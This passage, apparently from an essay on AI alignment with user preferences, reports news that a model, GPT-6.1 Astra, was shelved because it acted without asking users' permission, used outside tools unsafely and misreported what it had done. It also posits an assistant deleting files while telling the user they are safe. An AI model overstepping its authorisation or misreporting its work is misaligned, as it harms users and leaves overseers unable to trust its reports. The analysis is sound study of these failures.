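A recent case shows that an AI system can fail people without any obvious lack of information about them. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's story, the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

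Permission is one of the easiest preferences to learn, because a user can state it and a system can ask. GPT-6.1 Astra could have asked but didn't, even though it was more capable than earlier models and probably knew at least as much about what users want as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Staying within scope improved in one version and got worse in the next, which suggests that it depends on more than how much a model knows.

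GPT-6.1 Astra may have misjudged how much initiative people wanted, rather than understanding its limits and ignoring them. That would be a mistake about their preferences after all. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Users dislike both overreach and laziness, and the model had improved on laziness. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report didn't identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse, so outsiders can't check which explanation fits.

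Researchers could test this by describing the model's actions to it in a separate conversation and asking whether the user had authorised them. If the model answered correctly but still took the same actions when working, missing information would probably not be the cause. If it answered wrongly, better data about what users mean by their instructions might help.

By November 2026, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests because of the new models' risk levels in areas such as cybersecurity. Measures like these restrict what a system does, regardless of how much information it has about its users.

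Dishonest reports from an assistant would be a particular problem for neural feedback, because a decoder can detect a user's reactions only to what she sees. If an assistant deletes some of her files and tells her they are all safe, her brain will respond to the reassuring message, and the system will record that she is satisfied.
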